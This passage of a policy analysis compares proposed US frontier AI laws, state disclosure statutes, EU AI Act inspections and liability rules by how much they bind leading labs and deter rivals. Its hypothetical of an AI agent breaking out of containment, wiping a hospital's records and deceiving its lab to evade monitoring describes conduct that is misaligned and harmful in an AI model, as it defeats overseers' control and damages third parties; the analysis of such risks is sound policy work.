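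The bill would forbid any financial stake between a lab and its yearly auditor, and any payment that depends on the audit's result. These rules are sensible, but they still leave the lab free to hire a different auditor the next year. In *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) welcomed the bill but asked the sponsors to clarify some of its auditing provisions.

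A verifier would report at least every six months, to the lab and the department at the same time, so the lab couldn't hide bad findings from the department. The lab would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether that was enough. The bill largely leaves it to later regulations to set when a lab must make the changes.

The government could block a model only in an emergency. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order and defend them at a hearing if the lab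 asked for one.

Together, the two orders could keep a model off the market for 135 days, longer than Claude Fable 5.1's 93-day lead over the best open-weight model.

The ordinary fines are much lighter. A lab that refused to give its verifier access would face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Anthropic's annualized revenue is more than $65 billion, or about $178 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would take roughly 0.6% of that. Prosecutors could also ask a court to order compliance, which would probably worry the lab more. A lab that defied a suspension would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

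Labs could release models without waiting for a verifier. A lab could release a new model the day after one report, when the next might not be due for six months, although the department could demand an extra assessment. The largest labs would have to hire a verifier starting a year after the department licensed the first one able to take on work, and would never have to if it licensed none.

One part of the bill would protect labs from the government by making the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still cite other grounds, but an improvised order like the one against Fable 5 would be harder to defend.

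### The revised version

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, 2026, before the full text, according to Targeted News Service. On December 4, Hashim and colleagues reported that Obernolte had not formally joined the updated bill, though he and Trahan were still talking. The updated bill also relies on independent verifiers and would let the government block dangerous models. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so a lab's choice of verifier would matter a lot. Unlike the July version, it would leave stronger state laws in place.

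The MONITOR Act also relies on independent verifiers, but as part of a licensing scheme. The two bills could therefore bind a lab very differently even if similar testers examined it.

### Auditors by December 31

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to hire auditors without a law requiring it, in an accord they signed with the White House in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

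The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim to have an independent board committee meet by then. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the auditors will "monitor model safety". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

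The published commitments leave most of the six choices to the companies. Each company hires its own auditor and sets its own internal standards, and a board committee reviews compliance. The auditors could start work a month before those standards are due. The promise to have an auditor on January 1 is at least easy to check.

The accord does little to protect the six companies from competitors, because a company that didn't sign pays nothing under it. It could help them indirectly if cautious customers came to prefer audited suppliers, much as websites kept using Google after the GDPR.

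### The European Commission's inspections

The European Commission has had much stronger powers since August 2, 2026. Under the EU AI Act, the developers of the most powerful models evaluate them first. The Commission can then run its own evaluation if a developer's documents don't show whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a serious risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

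If the results are bad, the Commission can require new safeguards, restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, 3% would be nearly $2 billion, an amount the FRONTIER Act's $1 million daily fine would take more than five years to reach.

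No developer, including a newcomer, has to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The law also covers foreign developers who offer their models in Europe, so on paper the Commission has the same powers over American and Chinese labs, though it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. If the Commission has enough skilled staff to use these powers, they could bind a leading lab quite tightly without giving it much protection from competitors.

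### What a newcomer would pay

Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches when it tries to enter the frontier tier. OpenAI says it wants to reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". Khan replies that the blueprint doesn't state where the threshold lies or who pays, and the effect on start-ups depends on both.

One guide to the cost of testing is the budget for CAISI. Khan says an earlier draft of Obernolte and Trahan's legislation implied roughly $100 million a year. That is $20 million for each of five labs, and it would also cover work other than testing. Evaluations use little computing power compared with training, so most of the money would go on scarce experts and classified facilities. Even if a start-up had to pay the full $20 million, that would add only 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run.

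Newcomers would pay even less under the July FRONTIER Act. A new lab that had spent $3 billion on training but sold almost nothing would not need a yearly audit, because it would fall below the revenue threshold. Only the very largest companies would have to use the more expensive verifiers. A rival catching up with the leaders would therefore pay less than they did, so these rules would favor the rival.

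The CAISI evaluation OpenAI proposes would apply to the model rather than the company, so a newcomer might need one before it had any customers. But CAISI's budget would presumably cover the test itself, and the deadline would limit the wait. If CAISI ran late, a start-up could release its model anyway, just as OpenAI could. If Congress instead made everyone wait until CAISI had finished, the rule would work more like a license. It would bind OpenAI more tightly but also hold newcomers back more.

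A shortage of auditors could raise the cost of entry. Six very large companies had to find auditors in the same month of 2026, and few people are qualified to do the work. A start-up that needed an auditor soon afterwards might have to pay more or wait longer.

### Tests built around a lab's own methods

The leading labs could gain more from the content of the tests than from their price. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods with frontier developers, partly from measurements they supply. Khan considers this the most durable source of influence in the plan, because whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous.

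Suppose a leading lab stops its model from helping with biological weapons by screening every conversation, while a newcomer removes the dangerous material from its training data. If the official test measures how well the screening works, the leading lab only has to repeat a test it already runs, but the newcomer must build a screening system it may not need. If complying costs the newcomer $10 million and the leading lab $1 million (both invented figures), the test has raised the newcomer's costs more than the leading lab's without making either model safer. An open-weight developer would be even worse off, because it can't screen conversations on other people's computers.

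A test modeled on the leading lab's own safeguards would also bind that lab very little, since it would rarely fail. This can happen without bad faith, because any agency will need the labs' expertise. Khan proposes that the agency publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content. It would also help to test results instead of techniques, for example by checking whether novices get further toward a weapon with the model than without it, whatever safeguards the developer used.

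A leading lab has less to gain from mandatory testing if the government can stop a release. As with licensing, the leader would often be the first to face a new test, and its competitors could learn from its failure. Officials could also make the test harder later, so even a lab that had helped to design it couldn't count on passing. Whether a lab accepts the government's power to stop a release is therefore more informative than whether it supports testing. OpenAI's blueprint rejected that power, while Anthropic's proposal eight days later would let the government block or reverse a deployment.

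Mandatory testing binds a leading lab weakly when the lab can release a model that has failed its tests or hasn't finished them, as under OpenAI's blueprint. It binds moderately when a regulator can take a model off the market after a bad result, as the European Commission can.

Mandatory testing protects leading labs from new competitors only slightly, because it costs little compared with training and a law can exempt newcomers from most of the testing. It would protect the leading labs more if their own methods became the official test.

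## How strongly do disclosure duties constrain frontier developers?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require a large developer to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow that plan, and tell the state about serious incidents. They don't let an official block a model because its test results are bad. The developer decides most of what the plan contains, so how much these laws constrain it depends on what it commits to do.

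### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026.

All three laws use the same thresholds. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

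Frontier developers' main duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, lists ten topics the framework must cover. They include how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what it then does, how it keeps thieves from copying the model, and how it manages models that only its own employees use. The framework addresses catastrophic risk, defined by the same thresholds as in the July FRONTIER Act (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage).

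Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report can fit on a page, because the law requires only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

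The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, penalties and outside checks:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
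| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's law has two features that California's lacks. The amended text from the New York State Senate forbids large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a license, but the statement covers the company's owners and contact details rather than the safety of its models. The regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services, can also write rules and add reporting requirements.

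Illinois has a similar filing requirement and is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets the same limits on auditors' financial ties and fees as the FRONTIER Act would. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

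### Which incidents a lab must report

The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. Suppose the AI agent in the earlier example breaks into a hospital's network and wipes its records. The lab would have to report this if it had lost control of the agent and a patient was injured as a result, if the harm reached the catastrophic level, or if the agent had deceived the lab to get around its monitoring in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. But if the hospital restored its records from a backup and no patient was harmed, the lab probably wouldn't have to report the break-in.

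Near misses like this one are often the most useful incidents to study because they reveal a weakness before it kills anyone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan did not require an incident to cause actual harm, but left out the case of a model that deceives its developer.

The public won't see the reports that labs file, because all three laws exempt those reports from public-records requests. Each state will publish a yearly summary without company names. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's a year after that. The laws cover so few companies that officials may have to leave out a lot to keep the summaries anonymous.

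### The size of the fines

Anthropic's annualized revenue is more than $65 billion, so the largest fine for a repeat violation, $3 million, is less than half an hour's revenue. For a company that has only just passed the $500 million threshold, the same fine is 0.6% of a year's revenue, about 130 times the share it is for Anthropic.

The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws don't clearly cap fines for a continuing violation at $1 million a day, so a state might penalize several violations at once. If a New York court found 30 separate violations, the maximum fine would be $88 million, which is about half a day of Anthropic's revenue and far less than the European Commission could demand.

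A lab would probably worry more about the lawsuit than the fine. A state attorney general who sued could demand internal documents and question executives under oath, and large customers would read about the case. But only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a lab's legal risk depends on how much time and expertise one office can spare. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties but face no fine for missing a model report or an incident report.

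### How disclosure can constrain a lab

Disclosure duties constrain developers most clearly by making their published promises enforceable. Suppose a lab's framework says it won't release a model that could help make a biological weapon until certain safeguards pass a test, but the lab releases the model before then because a rival is about to launch something better. Before 2026 the lab would have risked only criticism. Now California's attorney general can sue it for breaking its own framework and for any misleading statement that it had complied. This matters for companies with a mediocre record on voluntary commitments.

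Disclosure also gives officials and courts evidence. A lab must keep the unredacted versions of its published documents for five years, so investigators can later check what it knew. All three laws leave other legal duties in place, so someone suing a lab for negligence could use the lab's own framework to show what precautions it considered necessary. If a law made disclosure a condition of immunity from lawsuits, disclosure could instead help protect the lab.

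Employees may be the strongest check, because they can see what the lab has redacted. California and Illinois forbid developers from silencing or punishing safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a California employee shows that making a report contributed to their firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

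SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer in another role who discovers a problem may have to rely on general whistleblower law. An earlier version of the bill referred simply to "an employee" (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). The protections cover reports to officials and managers, but not to journalists.

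Publication also lets outsiders criticize a lab, but how much they can usefully say depends on what the lab discloses.

### The lab writes its own promises

None of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety, and making labs' promises enforceable gives their lawyers a reason to make them vaguer. Suppose one lab promises to withhold any model that fails five named tests, and another promises to "consider appropriate mitigations". The attorney general could easily show that the first lab had broken its promise but would struggle to prove the same of the second. A careful lab could therefore end up more exposed to enforcement than a careless one.

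An earlier version of SB 53 would have required a document describing "in specific detail" the procedures a developer uses to test for catastrophic risk. The final law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic. New York's law is a little stricter, because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

A lab can also revise its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That deadline appears to run from the change itself, so a lab might loosen a promise, release a model under the looser version and explain the change up to a month later. A large developer would find this harder to hide, because the model report it publishes at release must summarize how it followed its framework.

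Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for models that automate AI research and models that help develop new biological or chemical weapons, two of the dangers the company watches for. Such revisions mean that the company being monitored sets its own thresholds. They may still be improvements, and a framework that nobody could change would soon be out of date.

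### What an outside reader can verify

A lab may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided it describes what kind of material it removed and why. These redactions can matter to outside reviewers. In October 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material that the public version leaves out.

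They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of its safeguards and training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples missing from the public version also led them to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

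So a member of the public who read the report carefully would have come away too optimistic about the monitoring. Redactions can mislead readers in this way even when they are made for legitimate reasons. Anthropic may not have redacted the examples to look better, since an account of where monitoring fails would also help attackers.

Jurkovic and colleagues also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. If a lab did use such a veto, the public might never learn that the review existed.

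The terms had improved by November, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out. Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive non-public data as well as the private report. It could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose Anthropic's redactions and say whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

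Enforcing a safety framework would depend on questions like this. If specialists with unusual access can say only that a company has plausibly crossed its own line, an attorney general would find it hard to prove a violation in court. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A law can make a lab publish its conclusions, but some of the evidence needed to check them doesn't exist yet.

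Outside review may still improve what labs publish. In May 2026, METR (2026) updated its review of Anthropic's February risk report and said it expected the company to revise the public version as anticipated in the review. But Anthropic invited this scrutiny, and a lab that feared an embarrassing review could choose not to ask for one.

From 2028, Illinois will be able to fine large developers that don't hire an auditor, and the auditors will have access to unredacted materials. But an auditor's main task is to judge whether the lab has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework. METR asked the more important question of whether the risk was in fact low.

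### Evidence from finance

American financial regulation has relied on disclosure for decades, and Guha and colleagues cite two studies that suggest when it works. Christensen, Hail and Leuz found that the mandatory adoption of international accounting standards mainly benefited places that strengthened enforcement at the same time. Honigsberg found that disclosure rules for hedge funds, which have sophisticated investors, helped even without regulatory enforcement. The funds changed their internal governance, which made their reports more accurate.

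Frontier AI shares features with each case. Many of the labs' customers are large companies that can afford experts to read a risk report. But hedge-fund investors read disclosures to protect their own money, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the lab's customers. A bank whose AI model works well has little reason to stop using it just because it might help someone else make a weapon. Disclosure about catastrophic risk therefore probably needs enforcement more than hedge-fund disclosure does.

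Guha and colleagues also list what makes securities disclosure effective, and AI has only part of it. Shareholders can sue for large sums over false statements, but the New York and Illinois laws state that they create no private right to sue. Financial analysts turn long filings into signals that ordinary investors can use. METR does something similar for AI, but few other organizations can. Investors can sell their shares within seconds, while a company that has built its software around one model can't replace that model so quickly.

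Anthropic has filed to go public, which might narrow the gap. Shareholders who believed a listed lab had misled them about safety could sue it themselves, with far more at stake than a $1 million fine.

### Effects on rivals

Disclosure costs little compared with training a frontier model. Suppose a framework, model reports and filings require $5 million of staff time a year (an invented figure). That would be about 1% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold and less than 0.01% for Anthropic. Guha and colleagues warn that companies often spend huge amounts of time and money on mandatory reporting. But a start-up doesn't have to write a framework until it passes the threshold, and 1% of revenue is unlikely to stop a company that large.

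Publication may even help newcomers, because a lab writing its first framework can study the leaders' thresholds, tests and safeguards instead of inventing its own. Illinois also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make labs easier to compare. Redacting trade secrets limits what rivals can learn about the models themselves.

One of the required topics could give the leading labs a small advantage. A framework must describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the largest labs have the most influence over what those are. A newcomer with a different approach to safety might have to explain why it departs from theirs. But the newcomer only has to describe its approach, so this advantage is much weaker than the one the leading labs would get from an official test based on their methods.

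### Disclosure as a way to avoid stronger rules

A less charitable explanation for the labs' support is that they accept disclosure to avoid stricter rules. The history of the California law fits this fairly well. After SB 1047 failed, its sponsor introduced SB 53, which an analysis for the California State Assembly called "very light-touch". SB 53 would have required yearly audits, but only from 2030, and drafters later removed them. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York kept SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

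Labs may prefer light rules for reasons other than wanting to do less about safety. CSIS suggests that companies like flexible frameworks because they want to make decisions that suit their own products and business models. Legislators have their own reasons to choose disclosure. Guha and colleagues observe that disclosure requires less technical expertise from the government than detailed standards would, and that people who disagree about how dangerous a technology is can still agree that the public should know more about it.

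Disclosure has not satisfied legislators so far, though the labs may have hoped it would. New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and tripled the fine for repeat violations. Illinois then required audits, less than ten months after Newsom signed SB 53. The stricter provisions were probably easier to pass because each state could build on definitions that the industry had already adapted to.

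A federal law could end this process by displacing the state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged a leaked Anthropic draft bill not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have preempted so much state law. The uncharitable explanation would fit a lab that supports state disclosure laws while seeking a weaker federal replacement much better than it would fit a lab that leaves states free to add to their laws.

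Disclosure duties constrain leading labs weakly, because each lab writes the promises it must keep and the fines are tiny compared with its revenue. The duties still make it harder for a lab to break a promise secretly, and the Illinois audits should strengthen them from 2028.

Disclosure duties barely protect a leading lab from competitors, because they cost little, mostly exempt smaller developers and let rivals learn from what the lab publishes.

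## Does liability weigh more on large labs or on small ones?

A lab can fully follow its published safety framework and still harm someone. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) suggests that making companies pay for such harm may be one of the strongest incentives to prevent it. But liability deters only a company with something to lose, so large and small labs respond to it differently.

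### What the victim has to prove

In the earlier example, an AI agent wiped a hospital's records. The hospital would struggle to prove negligence, because the lab holds most of the evidence and nobody has settled how careful an AI developer needs to be. Under strict liability, the hospital wouldn't have to prove negligence.

Negligence and strict liability also differ when the lab did nothing wrong. Suppose it ran every containment test that a careful developer would run, and the agent still broke out. The hospital bears the loss under negligence, but the lab bears it under strict liability. Strict liability therefore gives the lab a reason to look for precautions that a court wouldn't think to require, and to consider whether to release the agent at all. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* questions whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents if reasonable care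 can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that create large risks even when people take care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has done much of the work on liability for AI catastrophes, compares developing frontier AI to two such activities, blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He has in mind the training of frontier models, which is still uncommon, but the comparison is open to dispute because using AI is no longer uncommon.

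Product liability lies between the two rules, since the victim usually has to show that the product was defective. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot developer, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. A defect is hard to find in a system that even its developer doesn't fully understand. The AI LEAD Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would let a court infer a defect from the kind of incident that occurred, without the victim having to prove exactly what went wrong.

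### A $10 billion harm

An example with invented numbers shows how a company's size changes its incentives. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm over the next year, and a precaution costing $30 million would cut the chance to 0.5%. The expected harm would fall from $100 million to $50 million, so society would gain more from the precaution than it costs.

Under strict liability, a lab that could pay the full $10 billion would spend $30 million on the precaution, because doing so would save it $50 million in expected damages. A firm with only $1 billion in assets can't lose more than that, however much harm it does. The precaution would reduce its expected payment only from $10 million to $5 million, so it wouldn't spend the $30 million.

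Lawyers call the smaller firm judgment-proof because it can't pay the full damages a court could award. Shavell (1986) worked out the theory in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. In his hypothetical example, a power company with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company itself can't lose more than $100 million.

A negligence rule doesn't solve the problem. A court would consider it careless to skip a $30 million precaution that prevents $50 million in expected harm. A lab that took the precaution would owe nothing even if the disaster happened, so a large lab would save all $100 million of its expected damages. The small firm expects to pay only $10 million in damages, so it would skip the $30 million precaution and take the risk.

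Negligence does work better for companies of middling size:

| Company's assets | Saved under strict liability | Saved under negligence | Does it spend the $30 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion or more | $50 million | $100 million | Yes |
| $4 billion | $20 million | $40 million | Only under negligence |
| $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million | No |

Shavell proved the general version of this result. A company will take proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability, because proper care frees it from liability under negligence but only makes a payout less likely under strict liability.

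Strict liability would cost a leading lab more than negligence would. The lab would pay $30 million for the precaution and expect to pay another $50 million in damages, or $80 million in all. Under negligence it would pay only the $30 million. The small firm's expected cost is $10 million under either rule.

### Why small firms may gain a cost advantage

That comparison assumes both companies are equally likely to cause the harm, which is unfair to the large lab if it serves many more customers. Suppose instead the small firm has a tenth of the customers, a tenth of the risk, and a precaution that costs a tenth as much. It still skips the precaution, and its expected damages are $1 million. Under strict liability the large lab pays $80 million, or $8 million for every group of customers the size of the small firm's. The small firm can charge less because it expects somebody else to bear most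 of the harm.

In *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) also found, using a formal model, that strict liability puts large firms at a disadvantage unless they have some other advantage in production or accident prevention. Large AI labs probably do have one, because a containment test costs about the same to develop for a thousand customers as for a million. But this helps them only against rivals that also pay for the test.

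Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, holds the opposite view, that liability rules that vary by state would disadvantage smaller developers. Weil (2025) replied to him in *The Case for AI Liability*. Frazier has a point about ordinary lawsuits. A start-up sued over a $500,000 loss may pay its lawyers as much as Google would, and it would have to learn the same fifty sets of state rules with fewer people. The small firm has an advantage only when the possible harm exceeds what the firm is worth.

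A firm's market value can also differ greatly from the cash it holds. Van ’t Veld and colleagues assume that a company files for bankruptcy when damages exceed its market value, because that is what its shareholders stand to lose. If investors valued the firm with $1 billion in assets at $8 billion, halving the risk would be worth $40 million to them, so they would want the firm to buy the precaution. Many AI start-ups have valuations far above their cash, so they may be more careful than one would expect from their cash alone.

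The economist Beard argued in 1990 that judgment-proof firms might still take enough care, since an accident would wipe out whatever they had saved by being careless. Van ’t Veld and colleagues answer that such a firm would pay its spare cash to shareholders instead of leaving it exposed to claims. That answer fits AI start-ups poorly, because they keep their cash for the next training run. But Beard's effect is tiny when accidents are rare. If the firm in the example skipped the precaution, it would lose the $30 million it saved in only one case out of 200, so the precaution still costs it about $29.85 million.

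### What happened when liability increased

If the theory is right, an increase in liability should move dangerous work into small companies. A large company that expects claims for workplace diseases that appear long after exposure has a reason to hand the dangerous task to a separate small firm, which may have closed by the time the workers fall ill. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, tested this with a regression on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980. Van 't Veld and colleagues report that statistical studies have found significantly more small firms entering hazardous industries after liability increased.

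This evidence supports the theory, though a regression can't easily rule out other causes, such as large companies contracting out work to save on wages. The evidence also concerns harms that emerge slowly. An AI agent can do its damage in an afternoon, so the company behind it can't count on closing before the harm appears, though it can still have very little money to pay damages.

The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the limits on what a company might owe for an oil spill. Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would send less oil to the United States in ships they owned or managed, and the Danish company A.P. Moeller followed. Some shippers prepared to split their fleets into companies that each owned a single ship, so that one spill couldn't bankrupt the rest. A Texas oil trader offered to take on refiners' liability by owning their oil while it was at sea, for at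 least 10 cents a barrel. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers in the US trade in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. The law may explain only part of that increase, because it was in force only at the end of the period.

Something similar could happen in AI. A leading lab might decide that an agent with full access to hospital networks was too risky to sell, and a thinly funded company might then build one on an open-weight model. Hospitals might be no safer despite the lab's caution. The medical-device evidence fits this worry, since Rogers found that the safety gains he attributed to lawsuits came mostly from larger companies.

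### Compulsory insurance

One remedy is to require every developer to insure against the full $10 billion. Under strict liability, a fair premium would be $100 million without the precaution and $50 million with it. If the insurer can check whether the precaution has been taken, the small firm has a reason to spend the $30 million, because the precaution cuts its premium by $50 million. Shavell shows that compulsory insurance leads companies to take proper care under these conditions.

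The small firm's total cost rises from $10 million to $80 million. The leading lab's cost hardly changes, since it was already spending $30 million on the precaution and expecting to pay $50 million in damages:

| Under strict liability | Leading lab | Firm with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost without insurance | $80 million | $10 million |
| Cost with compulsory insurance | $80 million | $80 million |

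Compulsory insurance would therefore turn the small firm's advantage into a barrier to entry. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, $80 million is about 0.12% of a year's sales, but it would add 8% to the cost of a newcomer's $1 billion training run, four times as much as the government testing discussed earlier. A start-up with $20 million in revenue couldn't pay it. A leading lab that lobbied for the requirement could raise its rivals' costs at almost no cost to itself. The requirement might still be a good one, since the small firm's $10 million cost was low only because its potential victims carried the rest of the risk.

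The barrier would be lower under negligence. A firm that took the precaution would owe nothing after an accident, so in theory its premium would be close to zero and it would pay only the $30 million. In practice insurers would charge something, because courts sometimes misjudge who was careful.

This all depends on whether the insurer can tell how careful a company is. If it can't, it must charge every company $100 million, and none has a financial reason to take the precaution. Compulsory insurance can then make things worse, because the leading lab, which took the precaution when its own money was at risk, would stop. METR needed extensive private data to review Anthropic's safeguards and still couldn't settle some of the main questions, so an ordinary insurer might learn very little.

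Insurers may also be unwilling to cover AI liability. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers pulling back from AI. If nobody sold $10 billion of cover, a law requiring it would in effect ban every company too small to insure itself.

A law could openly require companies to have a minimum amount of assets, but Shavell points out that this excludes too many people. In his example, a chemical plant might cause losses of several million dollars, but its expected losses are only $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would keep out owners who could easily have paid the $100,000 and might have run the plant fairly safely. An AI law requiring $10 billion in assets would similarly bar the firm with $1 billion, even if it was willing to pay the whole $80 million, and would protect the leading labs better than most other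 rules would.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier AI companies insure one another through a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. The members would understand the technology better than an outside insurer and would have their own money at stake. But if the law required insurance and only the mutual sold it, the leading labs would help decide whether a new competitor could operate.

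Requiring insurance can't replace liability, because a company that can't be made to pay for a harm has no liability to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected when a California report suggested that insurance alone would make companies pay for the harm they cause.

### Making somebody else pay

Another remedy is to let victims collect from a richer company connected to the one that caused the harm. Shavell thinks this reduces risk if the richer company can control the poorer one.

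The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, takes this approach in a model bill for legislators. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and victims would not have to prove a defect. If several developers contributed to a model, each would be liable for the whole loss but could recover a share from the others. So if a leading lab and the firm with $1 billion both developed the model that caused the $10 billion harm, the lab might have to pay $9 billion or more. The lab would probably then supervise small partners closely or refuse to work with them.

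The AI LEAD Act would put pressure on customers instead. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a company that uses an AI system could ask a court to dismiss a claim against it if the developer is available and solvent. A hospital could be fairly confident that a leading lab would meet that condition, but not that a start-up would, so its lawyers would have a new reason to prefer the leading lab. Websites showed a similar preference for large vendors after the GDPR. The Future of Life Institute's bill would avoid this effect by exempting companies that deploy a model.

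Liability is harder to enforce against foreign developers. Moonshot could lose a lawsuit in an American court and, if it had no assets in the country, never pay. That would make it judgment-proof in the United States, however rich it is in China. The model bill would make a developer that releases a model's weights liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from modified versions. Amazon would have to take that liability seriously before releasing another Ergo, but Moonshot might ignore it.

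### Harms that liability may not reach

Liability also has to cope with harms much worse than $10 billion, and three problems weaken it there for labs of every size.

Victims may be unable to prove what caused the harm. Suppose a terrorist makes a pathogen with help from two chatbots, a textbook and a trained friend. Even under strict liability, the victims must show that one lab's model made a difference. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents establish who pays for damage by rogue agents, partly because both the developer and the user shape what a model does. Weil is more optimistic in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, where he expects AI harms to be fairly traceable to particular systems and to the people who developed and deployed them. This seems right for an agent that leaves a record of each step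 in a lab's logs, but it is less convincing for dangerous advice and for open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

The damages may also exceed what any lab could pay, in which case liability gives the leading lab too little reason to take precautions, as it does the small firm. If the harm in the example were $1 trillion instead of $10 billion, halving the risk would be worth $5 billion to society. A lab that could pay at most $100 billion would save only $500 million, so it would reject a precaution costing $1 billion.

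If a catastrophe killed most people or destroyed the courts, nobody would sue. A lab that cared only about having to pay damages would therefore ignore the outcome that worries safety advocates most.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

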